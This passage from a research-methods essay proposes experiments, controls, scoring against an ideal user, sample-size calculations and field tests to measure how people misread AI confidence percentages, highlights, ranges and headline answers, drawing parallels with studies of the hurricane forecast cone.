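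Applying this standard in a study of misreadings may remove the error the researchers want to find, because it requires telling people what "85%" means. Researchers could show half of the participants the display as it would appear in a real product, and show the other half the same display with a note defining the percentage as the chance that the whole answer is right. Errors in the first group would show how people interpret the display without an explanation. Errors in the second group would be mistakes in Hullman and colleagues' sense, and the difference in error rates between the groups would measure how much the definition helps.

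Each participant could take all three tests in random order. Taking one test may teach people something about the next, so the researchers should also analyze each person's first test separately.

### The size test

The size test changes only the stated confidence. A chatbot tells every participant that a medicine can cause blurred vision. Half see "95% confident" beside the answer and half see "55% confident". Participants then answer this question on a nine-point scale: "Suppose the medicine does cause blurred vision. How severe would it be?"

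The word "suppose" is needed because someone who thinks the side effect is unlikely might otherwise reasonably give a low rating for that reason. Once people assume that the event will happen, as in the oil-rig task by Padilla and colleagues, confidence has no bearing on severity, so the correct difference between the two groups is zero.

Researchers should repeat the question with mild, moderate and serious side effects, much as Padilla and colleagues used three starting sizes for the storm. If every side effect were serious, most ratings would be near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

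People might rate the harm higher at 95% than at 55% because they read the percentage as an amount of harm, or they might rate it higher at 55% because they find a doubtful answer more alarming. Both would be size misreadings, since the percentage doesn't measure harm. Adding a group that sees no percentage would show which figure had changed the ratings.

A second question tests whether people mistake confidence for the share of an answer that is right. Participants see 20 instructions with an overall confidence of 85%. Asking them how many instructions are wrong would give answers that are hard to interpret. Someone could answer "three" because they think 15% of the instructions are wrong, or because they understand the figure correctly but expect errors to occur together, since a 15% chance that all 20 are wrong also gives an average of three.

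A better question is "What is the chance that all 20 instructions are right?" People who take 85% as the chance that the whole answer is right will say about 85%, while those who take it as the share of instructions that are right will say zero or close to it, because they think three are wrong.

Researchers could run the test with both a plain percentage and a bar filled to the same level. If only the bar changed people's answers, its shape would be the likely cause, just as the cone's outline seems to cause people to misread the forecast.

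The parallel with the cone would look doubtful if severity ratings hardly differed between 95% and 55%, and if most people gave a chance close to the displayed figure when asked about all 20 instructions. For the ratings, the confidence interval would have to rule out any difference large enough to matter, such as half a point on the nine-point scale. A lack of statistical significance wouldn't be enough.

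### The boundary test for highlights

Witt and colleagues asked participants about towns at set distances from a storm's predicted path. An AI version of the study could use claims with set chances of being wrong, keep those claims the same, and move the boundary.

Every participant reads the same AI report, in which each claim has a small number showing its chance of being wrong. The groups differ only in which claims the system highlights. The table shows what happens to a claim with a 20% chance of being wrong.

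| Group | How the 20% claim appears |
|---|---|
| Highlights claims above 15% | Highlighted |
| Highlights claims above 25% | Plain, with other claims highlighted |
| Highlights nothing | Plain, with no claims highlighted |

Checking a claim costs a participant 3 cents, and accepting a false one costs 30 cents. Accepting the 20% claim unchecked therefore costs 6 cents on average, so people in all three groups should check it.

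If people misread the highlight as a boundary, the second group would check the claim less often than the third. If those two groups check it equally often but the first group checks it more, the highlight attracts attention without making plain text look safer. Comparing the same claim across groups also avoids the unfair comparison in the study of programmers.

Real chatbots rarely put a number on every claim, so researchers should also run a version without the numbers. In that version, a highlight gives people useful information, and they have some reason to check unhighlighted text less. Researchers should compare participants' judgments with the actual error rate. In the earlier example, 20% of all claims were false, compared with 18% of the unflagged ones. Researchers could give participants these figures and ask how many of the 17 unflagged claims they expect to be false. Three would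 be correct, and zero would clearly be a boundary misreading.

### The boundary test for ranges

For ranges, the researchers can show two groups the same forecast with different limits. Suppose an AI system's estimates of a repair bill follow a bell curve centered on $550, with a standard deviation of about $91. One group sees "between $490 and $610", with 50% coverage, and the other sees "between $400 and $700", with 90% coverage.

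Participants then set money aside for the repair. Each dollar they fall short costs them nine times as much as each dollar they set aside needlessly. The best amount is therefore the one that the bill has a 10% chance of exceeding, about $667 for both groups. People who treat the top of the range as a firm limit would set aside about $610 in the first group and $700 in the second.

The test compares how much the two groups set aside for the same repair, so participants don't need to calculate $667, which few could do. A large difference would suggest that people anchor on the limit, much as some students kept their evacuation cutoff at the cone's edge however wide the cone was.

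Afterwards, the researchers should ask how many of 100 repairs with a 90% range would cost less than the bottom figure or more than the top one. The correct answer is 10. This question should come last because it reminds people that bills can fall outside the range. It is also a weaker test, since someone can subtract 90 from 100 correctly and still treat $700 as the worst case.

If people checked the 20% claim equally often with and without highlights elsewhere, and set aside about the same amount with either range, the results would count against the parallel with the cone's boundary. An effect might also appear in only one half of the study, so the parallel could hold for ranges but not for highlighted text.

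### The centerline test

The centerline test keeps all the probabilities fixed and shows or hides the headline answer. Participants play a repair technician who has to pack spare parts before visiting a customer. A chatbot gives the chances of five possible faults:

| Fault | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fan | 5% |
| Pump | 50% |
| Sensor | 5% |
| Switch | 5% |
| Valve | 35% |

One group sees only this list, in alphabetical order, and the other sees it under the headline "Most likely fault: pump". Participants start each job with 20 points, lose 2 points for each part they pack, and lose another 20 if they arrive without the part they need.

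A part is worth packing if

chance of the fault × 20 > 2

or whenever the chance is above 10%. The technician should therefore pack a pump and a valve and leave the other three parts behind. The main measure is how many people pack the valve, which is the part for the second-likeliest fault. If the headline causes a centerline misreading, fewer people who see it will pack the valve.

This design follows the simulated hurricane by Meyer and colleagues. In that simulation, the track line raised concern even among people far from the predicted landfall, so researchers shouldn't assume that a headline is harmful.

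Only about half of the 356 Floridians in that study opened a forecast map, so the researchers used just that group to judge the line's effect. Researchers testing an AI display should likewise record whether people had the headline on screen, and for how long.

Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing the centerline parallel on AI displays. Their experiment used 10 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the AI got four of them wrong. Twenty people saw only the AI's answer, while another 20 also saw its probability for every option. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer chose the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw all the probabilities. But the second group also agreed with the AI less often when it was right, and overall accuracy was about the same (48.5% and 47%).

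This is only a partial test because both groups saw a headline answer. Each question also had only one right answer, so participants couldn't prepare for two possibilities at once, as the technician can.

If people who saw the headline packed the valve at least as often as everyone else, that would count against the parallel. To test the explanation for storm preparations, the researchers could add jobs in which one part fixes both of the two most likely faults. On those jobs, the headline should do no harm, even to people who think only about the pump.

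### Controls

Studies that ask true/false questions about a display need reverse-worded versions to detect people who agree with everything. Half of the participants could judge the false statement "The chatbot has already checked the claims it didn't highlight", and the other half could judge the true statement "Some claims that the chatbot didn't highlight may be wrong".

If *a* is the share who agree with any statement, and *m* and *g* are again the shares who hold the misreading and who guess, then:

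wrong answers to the false statement = *m* + *a* + *g*/2

wrong answers to the true statement = *m* + *g*/2

If 50% of people call the false statement true and 30% call the true one false, about 20% are agreeing out of habit. An "I don't know" option would reduce the guessing that remains in both figures.

Studies also need attention checks, which can exclude many participants. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 participants and excluded 83 for failing screening or attention checks. Meyer and colleagues excluded 11 who had rushed, for example by spending less than 45 seconds on the opening news articles.

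If researchers ask participants what "85%" means and exclude everyone who answers wrongly, they will remove the people whose misreadings the study is meant to detect. Padilla and colleagues avoided this by checking whether students understood the answer scale, for example by asking which of two wind gauges showed a higher speed. They excluded only three of 182 students. Researchers should also report exclusions for each group, because a confusing display might cause more people to fail the check or give up.

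Participants' choices are more informative when checks and errors both cost them real money. They may check everything if checking is free, or nothing if errors don't reduce their pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines how studies of human-AI decisions pay people, found that researchers have no standard approach to designing or reporting these payments. Papers should at least state what a check cost, what an error cost and how much a typical participant earned.

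Researchers also have to decide whether to reveal the right answer after each task. Feedback teaches people what a display means, so the main tests should leave it out. A later round could add it to find out whether misreadings fade with practice. In every trial of the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated the AI's accuracy and chose whether to do the task themselves or hand it to the AI. Recording the same estimates and choices in a display study would show whether people's beliefs changed before their behavior did.

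### Scoring choices against an ideal user

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people had when they decided. People often call reliance appropriate when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, but grading individual choices this way rewards luck. Someone who hears that rain is very likely and takes an umbrella has chosen well even if the day stays dry.

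Alternatively, a study can compare each participant with an ideal user who has the same information and always makes the choice with the best average payoff. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* uses two ideal users, one who sees the display and one who doesn't. The difference between their scores is the most that the display can be worth.

In the technician's task, the researchers would vary the most likely fault from job to job, so that for a user without the display, each of the five faults has a 20% chance. An ideal user without the display would pack all five parts, because each chance is above 10%. In the last column, 0 is that user's result and 1 is the result of an ideal user with the display.

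| User | Parts packed | Average points left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user without the display | All five | 10 | 0 |
| Ideal user with the display | The two likeliest | 13 | 1 |
| User who follows only the headline | The likeliest | 8 | −0.67 |

The user who follows only the headline does worse than an ideal user who never saw the display. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar result with real people, who used charts of competitors' likely bids to choose their own bids and scored below the no-chart benchmark with every type of chart.

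People can score below zero even if they learned something from the display. Users who follow only the headline, for example, know which fault is most likely but use that knowledge badly. Wu and colleagues separate failing to learn from failing to use what was learned by asking how well an ideal analyst could do after seeing only the participants' choices.

Here the analyst would see that someone packed a pump and conclude that the pump had a 50% chance of being the fault. The analyst couldn't tell from that choice which fault was second most likely, so the other four would get a 12.5% chance each. Because that is still above 10%, the analyst would pack all five parts and finish with 10 points. These users finish 5 points below the ideal. They lose 3 of those points by ignoring the differences among the other faults (belief loss) and 2 by packing too few parts even for someone who knew only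 the headline (optimization loss).

An average score can hide differences in how users read the display. If 60% of people pack both of the likeliest parts and 40% pack only the headline part, the average is 11 points, for a score of 0.33. Everyone would seem to have understood a third of the display, when most understood all of it and the rest misread it. Researchers should sort people by their pattern of choices over many jobs. Meyer and colleagues did this with information searches and found four patterns. The most common, shown by 58% of participants, was to use very few sources, usually television.

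Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same approach to AI advice. They distinguish the loss caused by relying on an AI system too often or too rarely from the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. When they reanalyzed an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, they found that people had relied on the AI too often, but that this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

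Someone who misreads the boundary might check a sensible number of claims but choose them by their highlighting instead of their chance of being wrong. Counting the checks would not reveal this.

Researchers can also use the ideal user to find flaws in a study before running it. Wu and colleagues describe an invented task in which people decide whether to salt a parking lot before a possible freeze. An ideal user would earn 92.0 cents per decision without looking at the forecast display and 94.3 cents after reading it. That 2.5% gain gives participants little reason to read the display carefully. In the technician's task the gain is 30%, from 10 points to 13, although a fixed fee for taking part would make it feel smaller.

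Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should judge participants' choices by the same rule that determined their pay. If participants are paid for every correct answer, it is unfair to criticize them later for not checking enough.

Researchers who ask people for probabilities can use a payment rule that makes honest answers pay best on average. One such rule charges $5 times the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes there is a 10% chance that a bill will fall outside a range loses 45 cents on average by saying 10%, and 50 cents by saying zero. Because honesty saves only 5 cents here, researchers might need higher stakes to make people think carefully about small probabilities.

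### How many people the study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect whether a redesigned AI display lowers the rate of boundary errors from 48%, as in the 2019 survey of Floridians, to 38%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). If each person answers once, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57) + 0.84 × √(0.48 × 0.52 + 0.38 × 0.62)]² / (0.48 − 0.38)² ≈ 384

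or about 385 people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.43 is the average of the two error rates.

The boundary test for highlights has three groups, so it needs about 1,155 people. If 30% fail the checks, as in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,650.

Smaller effects require far more people. Detecting a fall from 48% to 43% would take about 1,560 people in each group. Testing whether a 10-point effect appears with one display but not with another would take about 770 in each of four groups, because the test compares two differences, each with its own sampling error.

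Running three tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the misreadings existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one result was significant at the 5% level. Dividing that 5% among the three tests would solve the problem, but each group would then need about 510 people.

Repeated questions reduce the number of participants. Villavicencio and colleagues asked each person eight questions and, in planning the study, assumed a correlation of 0.20 between one person's answers. On that assumption, eight answers from one person are worth about 3.3 answers from different people:

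8 / (1 + 7 × 0.20) ≈ 3.3

About 116 people per group would then provide as much information as 385 people who answered once. But answering repeatedly may change how people read the display, so the researchers should recruit enough people for an analysis that uses only each person's first answer.

A sample of 385 per group is also large enough for a null result to be useful. If the two groups had the same error rate, the confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 7 percentage points either side of zero. The researchers could rule out a 10-point effect, though not a 5-point one.

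### Conversation logs and field tests

An experiment can isolate the effect of a display, but participants know that researchers are watching, and they care less about the answers than they would if the questions were their own. Records of real conversations avoid both problems.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user messages that followed. In about 369,000 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these messages into acceptance, checking (such as "What is your source?") and challenges (such as "The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

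Users checked answers with uncertain wording only slightly more often than other answers. After adjusting for topic, answer length and model, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher for answers with uncertain wording. If other answers had 10 checks per 100 acceptances, uncertain ones would have about 11. The wording may not have caused even this small difference, because chatbots may express more doubt about questions that users would have checked anyway.

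Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. Conversations about technical problems were nearly three times as likely to be in that top tenth as conversations about writing. A laboratory result from one kind of question might therefore not apply to another.

Chat logs could provide clues to each misreading. A user who asks "Which 15% is wrong?" after an answer marked "85%" has probably taken the figure as the share of the text that is correct. Researchers could count how often users ask about the other sentences when an answer hedges only one. They could also check whether users ask only about the first cause when a chatbot lists several.

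But these clues are ambiguous. A user may ask only about the first cause because they have already ruled out the rest. Biswas and Lin's records also don't show whether anyone clicked a link or looked for evidence elsewhere, so a user who verified an answer on another website and then moved on counts as having accepted it. The analysis leaves out people who stopped replying.

Developers could learn more by running the boundary test in a working product. A chatbot could randomly assign users to two groups, highlighting claims with more than a 15% chance of error for one group and more than 25% for the other. The developer would compare how often each group opened the source links for claims between those limits. The developer could also ask a small random sample of users one question about what they think it means when a claim isn't highlighted.

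Coding assistants would be a good place to start, because automated tests can show afterwards which parts of the code were wrong. Starting with medical questions would be risky, since someone could be hurt before the developer noticed that the display had made people less careful.

Field tests could also show how much laboratory results exaggerate the precautions people take. Meyer and colleagues warned that people in a simulated storm may overstate their willingness to take costly steps such as evacuating, and they called for real-world studies to measure the gap. Similarly, someone who pays 3 cents to check an AI's claim in an experiment may not spend five minutes reading a source at work.
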